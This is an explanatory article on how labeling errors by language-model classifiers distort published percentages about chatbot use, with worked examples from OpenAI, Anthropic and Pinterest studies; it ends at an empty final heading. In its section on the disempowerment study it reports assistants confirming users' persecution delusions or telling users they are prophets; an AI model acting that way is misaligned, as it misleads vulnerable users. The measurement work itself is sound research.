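# Measurement error in studies that use language models to label chatbot conversations

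## How a corpus of conversations becomes a percentage

Companies that run chatbots, and academics who study them, regularly publish figures on what people use chatbots for and how the chatbots behave. These figures come from a conversation corpus, a collection of real exchanges between users and a chatbot that a company holds on its servers or a research group has published. A corpus is too large for anyone to read in full. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and even a modest sample contains hundreds of thousands of conversations. Researchers therefore use a language model, the same kind of system that powers the chatbot, to label each conversation, for example as "writing" or "related to work". A program then counts the conversations with a given label and divides by the total to get the published percentage.

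Labeling conversations with a language model is cheap. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, put the cost of running 100,000 conversations through Anthropic's system at $48.81. The method also protects privacy, because researchers don't have to read what people tell chatbots about their health, money and employers. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, researchers on the company's 2025 usage study read no user messages. But the model gets some labels wrong, and these are counted along with the correct ones.

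### Who publishes these figures, and about what

The largest studies come from the companies that run the chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues, at Anthropic, sampled one million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and academic co-authors, analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and is the source of the often-repeated finding that more than 70% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. At Microsoft, Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analyzed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries had with Bing Copilot in 2024.

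Academics without access to a company's logs mostly use public corpora, usually WildChat. Its creators collected 1,039,785 transcripts from 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of OpenAI's models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 of these transcripts. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from the OpenAI paper with the same main title, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations.

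Outsiders have had few ways to check the companies' numbers. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic has since tried a partial remedy, a pilot described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied their own questions using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. They received only totals and descriptions, not the conversations themselves.

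Most of the published percentages concern topics. In a study of research use that Anthropic released on November 5, 2026, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Other percentages concern the values that come up in a conversation, and whose they are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for, among other things, users who hand their moral judgments over to the assistant. The remaining claims are about the behavior of the user or the model, such as whether people direct the work or leave it to the model, and whether the model pushes back. Such behaviors can be very rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

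### One conversation under fixed categories

In an invented conversation, a tenant sends a chatbot eight messages. She first asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a scratched floor. In the second message she asks for a letter demanding the money back, and in the next five she asks for changes to the letter, such as making it firmer or shorter, or adding the date she moved out. In the last message she asks what to cook for six people on Saturday.

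In the older and simpler design, researchers settle the categories before the model processes anything. They write a labeling prompt, which defines each category and tells a language model to answer with one of them. A language model used this way is called a classifier. Labeling prompts can be very short. One in the appendix to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of the Australian part of WildChat, essentially tells the classifier to answer 1 if the user's last message looks like part of a job and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt gives an example of each: "rewrite this HR complaint" for 1 and "does ice reduce pimples?" for 0. The tenant's letter is also a complaint, and only the surrounding messages show that it is a private one.

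Another prompt in the same appendix sorts messages by what the user wants. Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means having the chatbot carry out a task, and Expressing covers what is neither, such as personal reflection or play. OpenAI's study introduced this scheme and applied it to single messages, with the ten messages before each one as context, because a message like "make it firmer" means nothing alone. Labeling single messages suits people who keep one long conversation going and jump between subjects. By this method the tenant contributes two Asking messages (the deposit and the dinner) and six Doing messages. The study also sorted messages into 24 topics, collected into a few broad groups. Her letter and its revisions would add six messages to the Writing group, and her dinner message would add one to Seeking Information, which includes recipes.

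Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same 24 topics but gave each conversation a single label. To limit cost, they ran the classifier on only the first five exchanges. With this method, the tenant's conversation counts once, most likely as Writing. The dinner isn't included in the classifier's input because it comes up in the eighth exchange.

Daepp and Slaughter also labeled whole conversations by purpose, as schooling, paid work, household production, personal care or leisure. The tenant's conversation probably belongs under household production, which they define to include personal finance and obtaining housing. But a model first summarized everything the user had discussed across all of her sampled conversations, and the classifier received that summary along with the conversation to label. If the tenant's other conversations were all about her work as a property lawyer, the classifier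 might well label the same eight messages as paid work.

After that there is only arithmetic. If 150,000 of 600,000 conversations carry the label "household production", the study reports 25%.

### The same conversation, grouped by similarity

Researchers who sort conversations into a fixed list of categories can miss uses that aren't on the list. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to find uses of Claude that nobody at Anthropic had thought to look for, so they built Clio, a tool that builds its categories from the conversations themselves. They published the design in December 2024. Other researchers had already grouped and summarized general text in similar ways, and Clio applied the idea to millions of conversations with a major chatbot.

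Clio begins with questions about each conversation, called facets. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation had. For others, such as which task the user wants done, a language model writes a short answer, under instructions to leave out private details. For the tenant, this summary step might produce: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to draft a letter to a landlord to recover a rental deposit." The summary leaves out her name and address, as it should, but it also leaves out Saturday's dinner.

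From here on, the tool works only with the one-sentence summary of each conversation. An embedding model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings. K-means clustering then sorts these lists into k groups. It places k center points, assigns each list to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned lists, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The analysts choose k, which can run to many thousands for a large corpus. The tenant's summary should land close to summaries of other conversations about writing to a landlord.

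A model then receives a sample of each group's summaries and writes a title, such as "Draft correspondence about rental disputes", and a description. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model pass removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Thousands of titles are too many to read, so the tool combines the groups into broader ones, then does so again, and a model names the new groups each time. In one WildChat example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user wanted a caption for a video about small-business marketing. The tool put the request in a group named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", then in a wider one for social media content across platforms, and at the top level in one for digital marketing and business content. The upper levels can be very broad. "Explain concepts and solve problems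 across diverse fields" included both a question about what is "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and another about graphics-chip use while training a language model. The published percentage is the share of conversations in a group, at whichever level the researchers choose to report.

The newest studies often combine the two designs. Anthropic's tool Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, now handles both. It groups the answers to open-ended questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the groups to get a sense of what each category contains, because two runs over the same data produce different groupings. The Stanford team's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026),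 which appeared in November, used the tool to answer 17 questions about 249,834 Claude conversations, such as how much was at stake in the task and where the collaboration ran into friction. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who published in September, ran both designs side by side on their donated histories, with a separate grouping for each country.

### True rate and measured rate

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 conversations involve a housing dispute. The true rate is the share that really do, under a stated definition of "housing dispute". The measured rate is the share to which the classifier gives the label. With invented counts, the two come apart like this:

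| | Really a housing dispute | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives the label | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier withholds it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The measured rate, which is the one a report would give, is 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%. The classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real housing disputes that it labels as such, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other conversations that it wrongly labels as housing disputes, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Of the 125 conversations labeled as housing disputes, 45 are labeled wrongly, or 36%, a share that is easy to confuse with the FPR.

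Filling in such a table requires knowing which conversations really are housing disputes. In practice, people read a sample and decide, and researchers check the classifier against these decisions, called reference labels. In Daepp and Slaughter's study, two researchers labeled 590 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and used the result to improve the labeling prompt. They then labeled another 756 separately, without seeing the classifier's answers, and compared. The "really" columns of a real table therefore hold human judgments, and only for the sample. Where privacy rules keep researchers from reading the corpus, they cannot fill in the table from it even for a sample.

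Grouping makes the table even harder to draw up because each category is named only after the conversations are in it, so there is no definition to apply beforehand. A reader can go through a group named "rental disputes" and pick out the conversations that don't belong, but finding the rental disputes placed elsewhere would mean searching every other group.

### Where errors enter

The tenant's conversation can go wrong at five points on its way to a percentage.

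- The definition of the category may leave it unclear whether a polite letter about a scratched floor is already a "dispute", and the true rate itself depends on the answer.
- The summary step can drop part of a conversation, as it dropped the dinner, and nothing later in the process can bring it back.
- The classifier can misapply a perfectly clear definition, for instance by taking the tenant's letter for office work.
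- The grouping can scatter rental disputes over several groups because the summaries happen to word them differently, or mix them with complaints about noisy neighbors under a title that fits only half the members.
- A company can replace the classifier or reword the prompt between one report and the next, and the measured rate may then move although users are doing exactly what they did before, an effect known as label drift; Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), one of a regular series on how people use Claude, lists several changes of method since the previous edition, among them a new classifier.

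## How false positives and missed cases change a measured rate

Missed cases lower a measured percentage, and false positives raise it. In the table of 1,000 conversations, the classifier missed 20 of the 100 housing disputes and wrongly labeled 45 other conversations as disputes, so it counted 125. On another corpus, the rate measured by the same classifier could be too low, exactly right or fifty times too high, depending on how common housing disputes are there.

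Let p stand for the true rate. Housing disputes make up a share p of the corpus, and the classifier labels a fraction of them equal to its TPR. All other conversations make up the remaining 1 − p, and the classifier wrongly labels a fraction of those equal to its FPR. Adding the two gives:

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

For the housing disputes, the measured rate is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 12.5%. The next table uses the same classifier (TPR 80%, FPR 5%) and varies only the true rate.

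| True rate | Real disputes labeled, as share of corpus | Other conversations labeled, as share of corpus | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

At a true rate of 20%, the errors cancel. The classifier misses a fifth of the disputes, which is 4% of the corpus, and wrongly adds another 4%. The two errors are equal when p = FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR), here 0.05 / 0.25. The measured rate is too low when the true rate is above that point and too high when it is below. So if a classifier's total matches the human total on a test sample, the sample's true rate may be near the point where the errors cancel, and the match won't hold in a corpus with a lower rate of disputes. Even when the total is right, a fifth of the conversations labeled as disputes are about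 something else, which matters for any later study of what the disputes are about.

### Rare properties

The measured rate barely changes in the bottom rows. It can't fall below about 5%, even in a corpus with no housing disputes, because the classifier wrongly labels 5% of the other conversations as housing disputes. Missed cases lower the measured rate by at most a fifth of the true rate with this classifier. False positives come from conversations without the property, which make up almost the whole corpus when the property is rare. As a proportion of the true rate, the error is FPR / p − (1 − TPR + FPR). The first term grows without limit as p shrinks, while the second stays fixed.

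Pinterest, the image-sharing site, measures what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy, which is often a very small share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which draws a sample of viewed content every day and has a language model label it against the written policy. The items are images and videos rather than conversations, but false positives and missed cases change the measured rate in the same way.

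In their example, 0.1% of views break the policy, and the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violations, and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also wrongly labels 999 of the other 999,000 views as violations. The measured rate is therefore 1,899 per million, about 90% too high, and more than half of the views labeled as violations are not violations, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all views. A classifier with the same FPR that missed half of the violations would give a more accurate rate, 1,499 per million, because its extra misses would offset more of the false positives.

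For this reason, Dobi and colleagues write their labeling prompts to keep the false positive rate as low as possible, and accept some missed violations within a set limit. They are also suspicious of sudden rises, since errors on rare content tend to push the measured rate up. When an alert goes off, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to policy experts before accepting the rise as real. The experts usually find that the false positives are close to what the policy forbids, so an inflated rate still reflects content users may not have wanted to see.

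The FPRs of actual language models can differ by far more than they do in this example. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained human reviewer on items that policy experts had already labeled. The models' FPRs ranged from 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's to 4.5 points above. A test set with many borderline items would exaggerate such gaps, but even gaps a small fraction of this size would be much larger than a violation rate of 0.1%.

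### Working back to the true rate

If researchers know the measured rate, the TPR and the FPR, they can solve the formula for p:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, now named after them, in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the housing disputes, it gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, the true rate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the classifier errs as often in the corpus as in the sample on which researchers measured its TPR and FPR. This assumption can easily fail. A classifier for suicidal intent will rarely wrongly flag a question about spreadsheets, but will more often wrongly flag song lyrics or a crime novel, so an FPR measured on office work would be too low for a corpus full of fiction. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by using the same random sampling and weighting methods for their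 validation items as for their daily sample.

Any error in the estimated FPR also carries over to the corrected rate almost one for one. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. If the estimated TPR is off by five percentage points, the corrected rate is off by about 0.005 points. If the estimated FPR is off by only 0.05 points, the corrected rate is off by more than 0.05 points, or over half the true rate. Pinterest, whose validation sample adds noise of its own, normally publishes the uncorrected metric. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers approaches the size of change the metric has to detect.

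The formula returns a negative number when the assumed FPR is higher than the measured rate. Since false positives are part of the measured rate, an FPR that high is impossible for any classifier better than chance, apart from sampling noise. Every published rate is therefore an upper limit on the FPR of the classifier that produced it. For a rare property this limit is low, but an FPR just below it would still mean that nearly all of the positive labels are false.

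### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Labeling errors matter a great deal when percentages are as small as those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

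Others soon turned these figures into numbers of people. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cited the 0.07% alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had announced. An article on the Australian Psychological Society's website multiplied the rates by the number of users to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

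OpenAI cautioned that with events this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behavior change. It explained in a footnote that to catch a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false positives, much as a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test caught every sick person and wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy people, it would flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.

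The post gives neither a TPR nor an FPR for the classifiers behind these estimates, and doesn't say whether OpenAI had already adjusted the percentages for errors. If they are raw measured rates, the true rates depend on the error rates like this:

| Assumed TPR | Assumed FPR | Implied true rate, psychosis or mania (measured 0.07%) | Implied true rate, suicidal planning or intent (measured 0.15%) |
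|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.078% | 0.167% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.067% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.022% | 0.111% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.120% | 0.280% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.040% | 0.200% |

With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 0.01% leaves the psychosis figure almost unchanged, at about 530,000 of 800 million users, while an FPR of 0.05% cuts it to about 180,000. These FPRs mean wrongly flagging one in 10,000 or one in 2,000 users without signs of psychosis. Both would be remarkably low for such a delicate judgment, yet the resulting estimates differ by 350,000 people. The suicide figure changes less because it is about twice as high, but it still falls by about a quarter at the higher FPR.

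False positives of this kind could include a novelist writing a delusional character or a nursing student revising for an exam. OpenAI has acknowledged, in describing how it handles possible threats of violence, that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent, and it has described people reviewing flagged activity in context. Missed cases are just as plausible. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company says that warning signs can be subtle and spread over several messages, or over separate conversations that each look harmless. A classifier that judges one message at a time would miss such a user, so the rows with a TPR of 50% may be closer to the truth.

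That update, from May 2026, contains no new prevalence estimates. Since the first estimates, the number of users has grown to more than a billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026). If the 2025 percentages had stayed the same, they would now mean 700,000 and 1.5 million people. There is no particular reason to think they have, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be directly comparable.

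### From messages to users

A false positive rate that is negligible per message can be substantial per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 0.01% of harmless messages, and a study counts a user as soon as any one of their messages is labeled. If the errors are independent, a user who sends n harmless messages has a 1 − 0.9999^n chance of being wrongly counted. That chance is about 0.1% for 10 messages, 1% for 100, and 9.5% for 1,000.

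So 1% of the healthy people who send 100 messages a week would be wrongly counted as showing signs of psychosis, 14 times the share that OpenAI published. Over a year, about 40% of them would be counted at least once. These false positives would also make heavy users appear to have worse mental health than light users, even if there were no difference.

OpenAI's classifiers can't be behaving quite like this, as its own two percentages make clear. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week. If labels fell on messages at random, a message rate of 0.01% would give a user rate of about 0.25%. The published user rate is 0.07%, so the flagged messages must be bunched together, with three or four to each flagged user. Real episodes of psychosis or mania would produce that pattern. But so would the novelist, whose every chapter sets off the same false alarm. (The comparison doesn't work for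 the suicide figures, because OpenAI counted implicit signs in messages but only explicit ones in users.)

### How much checking a low FPR takes

Telling a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01% from one of 0.05% requires testing the classifier on conversations that truly lack the property. If the FPR were exactly 0.01%, the chance of no false positives in n such conversations would be 0.9999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. So researchers need roughly 30,000 of these conversations without a false positive to say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.01%. In general, if a test produces no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about three divided by the number of conversations tested, so 300 conversations put the FPR below 1% and 3,000 put it below 0.1%.

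A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 conversations. Even a classifier with an FPR of 0.005%, which is comfortably good enough, would have only a 22% chance of getting through the test of 30,000 without an error. Most of the conversations would be easy to label, since most are about recipes, homework or code, but the readers would have to make fewer mistakes than the classifier. In tests that OpenAI reported in 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's replies to judge whether they were appropriate. These tests don't show whether the classifier had picked out the right users.

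Researchers can estimate the share of false positives with less reading by checking a sample of only the conversations that the classifier labeled. If 60 out of 200 are real cases, then about 30% of the measured rate is real, and no one has to read 30,000 conversations to find out. This sample can't measure missed cases, which are rare and spread among the unlabeled conversations. Dobi and colleagues handle the shortage of real cases by giving content that other models score as risky a higher chance of entering the daily sample, and then giving each item a correspondingly lower weight in the total. For three policies, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4. But the method requires a risk score for every item in advance, and people who are allowed to look at the items.

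### The disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues published far more about their classifiers than OpenAI did, so their study can serve as a complete worked example. They measured how often a conversation with Claude has the potential to leave users less able to run their own lives, and they distinguished three kinds of this "disempowerment potential". Reality distortion is the risk of false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a user's suspicion that the neighbors are spying on them. Value judgment distortion is the risk that users hand over their moral judgments to the assistant. Action distortion is the risk that they hand over value-laden decisions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it. Because the researchers could see only single conversations and not what people did afterwards, they mainly rated the potential for harm.

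The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations in which disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. The shares below, out of all 1.5 million conversations, come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

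| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in the sample, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they measured, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

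The researchers checked the ratings on conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic's staff may read. They kept those in English and picked a mix of predicted severities, with extra severe cases because these are rare. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which made 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 74.29% of cases and was within one level in 96.29%. The study doesn't report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, or a TPR and FPR for the severe level.

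Agreement within one level is a poor guide to the accuracy of the severe rates because it counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. False severe labels are most likely to come from moderate conversations, which are much more common than severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated 16% of the truly moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those errors would account for every severe case. For action distortion, less than 2% would be enough. Action distortion was also one of the harder scales for matching the human ratings, so its severe rate, the lowest of the three, is also the least reliable.

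In any case, the sample was too small to settle the matter. Fifty conversations without a false severe label would show only that the false positive rate is below about 6%. The first filter helps, because Opus never saw the vast majority of harmless conversations and so couldn't mislabel them. Of the conversations it did see, Opus rated about 1% as severe for reality distortion and 0.23% for action distortion, so false positive rates of 1% and 0.23% among those conversations would be enough to produce all of the severe ratings. Ruling this out would have taken around 300 clean conversations for reality distortion and 1,300 for action distortion, all of the kind that pass the filter and none falsely labeled severe. Showing that at most a tenth of the severe labels are false would take about ten times as many.

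The severe cases may still be mostly real. Sharma and colleagues describe groups of conversations in which the assistant confirms that intelligence agencies are persecuting users or tells users that they are prophets, and these don't read like borderline calls. But the descriptions also show some definite mistakes. The scale for authority projection was meant to find users who submit to the assistant, for instance by calling it "Master". In the second most common pattern among the conversations it picked out, users instead made the assistant call *them* master. The researchers attribute this to imperfections in the classifier. One of the groups rated moderate for vulnerability consisted of extended roleplay about fictional characters in crisis, and it was unclear whether most of the users were in distress themselves.

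The paper's confidence intervals don't account for labeling errors. For users who appeared to have acted on a distorted belief, the study gives a rate of 0.048%, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval reflects only random variation in a sample of 1.5 million and assumes every label is right. The researchers adjusted the labeling prompt until its results agreed with their own judgment on a handful of real examples. They argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections during this process. That argument is reasonable but limited, because when the rate is 0.048%, even a classifier that almost never raises a false alarm can be wrong in about half of the cases it flags. The researchers say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

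The filter causes missed cases. Researchers tested it by running both models on 5,000 feedback conversations. The filter discarded 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, and a larger share of the mild ones. If it discards the same 11.7% in ordinary traffic, correcting for the missed cases would raise a measured rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion to about 0.086%, a small correction for this field.

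It is hard to know whether the filter performs the same on ordinary conversations as on the feedback conversations used to test it. It let through about 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of ordinary ones, so the two sets differ considerably. The test also used Opus as the standard, so it can't detect a kind of harm that both the filter and Opus miss. Some of the cases counted as missed may also be false positives by Opus that the filter correctly removed. Opus never labeled 1,389,164 of the ordinary conversations. If one in 10,000 of those involved severe action distortion, that would add about 139 cases to the 250 or so that the study found.

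The study's headline finding is that severe cases of each kind occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. False positives only raise the measured rate, so correcting for them would not push it above that limit, but missed cases could mean the true rate is higher. For action distortion, the filter and Opus together would have to miss five out of six real cases for the true rate to exceed one in a thousand. For reality distortion, measured at 1 in 1,300, they would have to miss only about a quarter. If the filter misses 12% of real cases, Opus would need to miss just 14% of the rest to reach that total.

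## What human labels can and cannot confirm

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier by comparing its ratings with one person's. Most studies that label conversations with a language model run a similar test and usually report raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, or both. These numbers measure how closely a classifier's labels match a person's, but not how far the published percentage is from the true rate.

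### Agreement, kappa and the error in a rate

Suppose that human readers find a housing dispute in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and that a classifier labels 30 conversations as disputes, 15 of them correctly. The classifier has made 15 false positives and missed 5 disputes, so it agrees with the readers on the other 980 conversations, a raw agreement of 98%. A program that never applied the label would also reach 98%, because it would be wrong only about the 20 disputes.

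The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take out the agreement that comes about by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each kept their actual labeling rate but chose conversations at random. In the example, the humans give the label to 2% of conversations and the classifier gives it to 3%. At random, both would give it 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of the time and both would withhold it 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of the time, for a total of 95.12%. Observed agreement is 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.59. Kappa is 0 for the program that never gives the label.

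Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called the cutoffs arbitrary. This classifier is at the top of their moderate range, and its measured rate is 50% too high, at 3% when the true rate is 2%. Other invented classifiers, tested on the same 1,000 conversations, show that kappa is only loosely connected to the error in the rate.

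| Conversations labeled as disputes | Of these, real disputes | Raw agreement | Kappa | Measured rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 2% |
| 30 | 15 | 98% | 0.59 | 3% |
| 30 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 | 3% |

The classifier with a kappa of 0.49 gives exactly the right rate, while the one with a kappa of 0.80 gives a rate that is 50% too high. False positives and missed cases both lower kappa, but they offset each other in the rate. Kappa is the better guide to whether individual labels are reliable. To judge the rate, readers need the counts of both kinds of error.

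Kappa also depends on the mix of conversations in the test sample. The classifier with a kappa of 0.59 has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of about 1.5%. On a test sample in which half the conversations were disputes, its raw agreement would fall to 87% but its kappa would rise to 0.73. Researchers often have good reasons to add extra cases of a rare property to their test sample, but the resulting kappa doesn't describe the classifier's performance on the corpus.

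Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the classifier that sorts conversations into Asking, Doing and Expressing against 194 human labels. Agreement was substantial overall, but for Expressing the true positive rate was 78%, and only 35% of the items the classifier labeled Expressing were correct. The classifier therefore counted 0.78 / 0.35, or about 2.2, Expressing items for every real one. One of the paper's main findings is that Expressing rose from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. If the classifier overcounted by the same factor throughout the corpus, a measured 20% would mean a true rate of about 9%. The real factor could be larger or smaller, depending on how common Expressing is.

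The researchers had also dropped ambiguous cases to arrive at the 194 items. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of clear conversations and 55% of ambiguous ones, and a quarter of all conversations are ambiguous. Its accuracy would be about 81% on the whole corpus but 90% on a test that excludes the ambiguous ones.

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, the model and a human reached a kappa of 0.715 when they sorted 100 conversations into ten domains, such as housing, healthcare and immigration. That is an average of ten conversations per domain, with fewer in the small ones. An overcount as large as the one for Expressing could easily go unnoticed in a small domain.

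### The checks behind OpenAI's usage study

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues couldn't test their classifiers on the messages they were studying, because they had promised that no researcher would read them. Instead, people labeled messages from WildChat, a corpus that OpenAI expects to underrepresent sensitive uses. According to a review on the Thoughtful Technologist site, this validation set had 149 conversations, and the human labelers agreed with each other on the topic with a kappa of 0.46. On interaction quality, a judgment of how satisfied the user was, their kappa was only 0.13. Other secondary accounts of the paper report that, for whether a message is related to work, kappa was 0.66 among the humans and 0.83 between the classifier and the human majority. They also report that the classifier reached about 0.14 for interaction quality.

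OpenAI still uses the same labeling prompts and now publishes monthly usage figures based on 100,000 messages a month. Its *Download data and methodology* describes the same kind of check against WildChat but gives no kappas. With 100,000 messages, the random sampling error in a share is about 0.3 percentage points at most. The labeling error is much harder to estimate. If about half the test messages were related to work, a kappa of 0.83 means that the classifier and the majority differed on about 13 of 149. Even if those 13 split evenly between false positives and missed cases, a different 149 messages could have split differently, which gives the work share a margin of nearly five points either way. That margin is still small compared with the more than 70% of use found to be unrelated to work, provided the classifier errs on private messages about as often as it does on WildChat.

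The classifier agrees with the human majority (a kappa of 0.83) better than people agree with each other (0.66), partly because a majority makes fewer mistakes than any one of its members. Suppose three people label each message, half of the messages are about work, and each person is right about 91% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of them will then agree with a kappa of about 0.66. Their majority is right about 97.5% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same message. A classifier that is as accurate as one person would have a kappa of about 0.77 with that majority. So about two thirds of the gap between 0.66 and 0.83 would appear even if the classifier were no better than a single labeler. To reach 0.83, it would have to be right about 94% of the time, which is modestly better than a single labeler. A fairer comparison would test the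 classifier and one of the humans against the same majority, formed by the remaining humans.

Human labelers' mistakes are correlated. If three labelers all mistake a tenant's formal letter to her landlord for office work, the majority label is wrong, and a classifier that makes the same mistake gets a higher kappa. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share some common human misreadings.

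For interaction quality, the human labelers barely agreed. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.13 means agreeing less than 57% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Under the same assumptions as before, each person would be right 68% of the time and the majority of three about 76%. A perfect classifier would then reach a kappa of about 0.5 with the majority, well above the actual classifier's 0.14. Either the classifier is poor at this task, or the text often doesn't show how satisfied the user was. The kappas alone don't establish which. Users' own actions, such as clicking thumbs down, would be a better reference for satisfaction than a stranger's guess.

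*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot conversations change over time, ran into the same difficulty with a label for whether the chatbot completed the user's task. Two human annotators agreed on 62% of the samples, with a kappa of 0.25. The model agreed with the first annotator on 52%, with a kappa of 0.29, and with the second on 39%, with a kappa of 0.12. The model and the first annotator agreed less often than the two humans did but had a higher kappa, because their chance agreement was about 32%, compared with 49% for the humans.

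The researchers deliberately chose a sample that included rare labels. After reweighting it to match the corpus, they estimated that the two annotators would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations. The annotator with the lower agreement on the original sample had the higher agreement after reweighting. Most likely this person usually chose the answer that the model gives most often in the corpus, in which case the high agreement would be weak evidence of the model's skill.

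### Blind and non-blind checks

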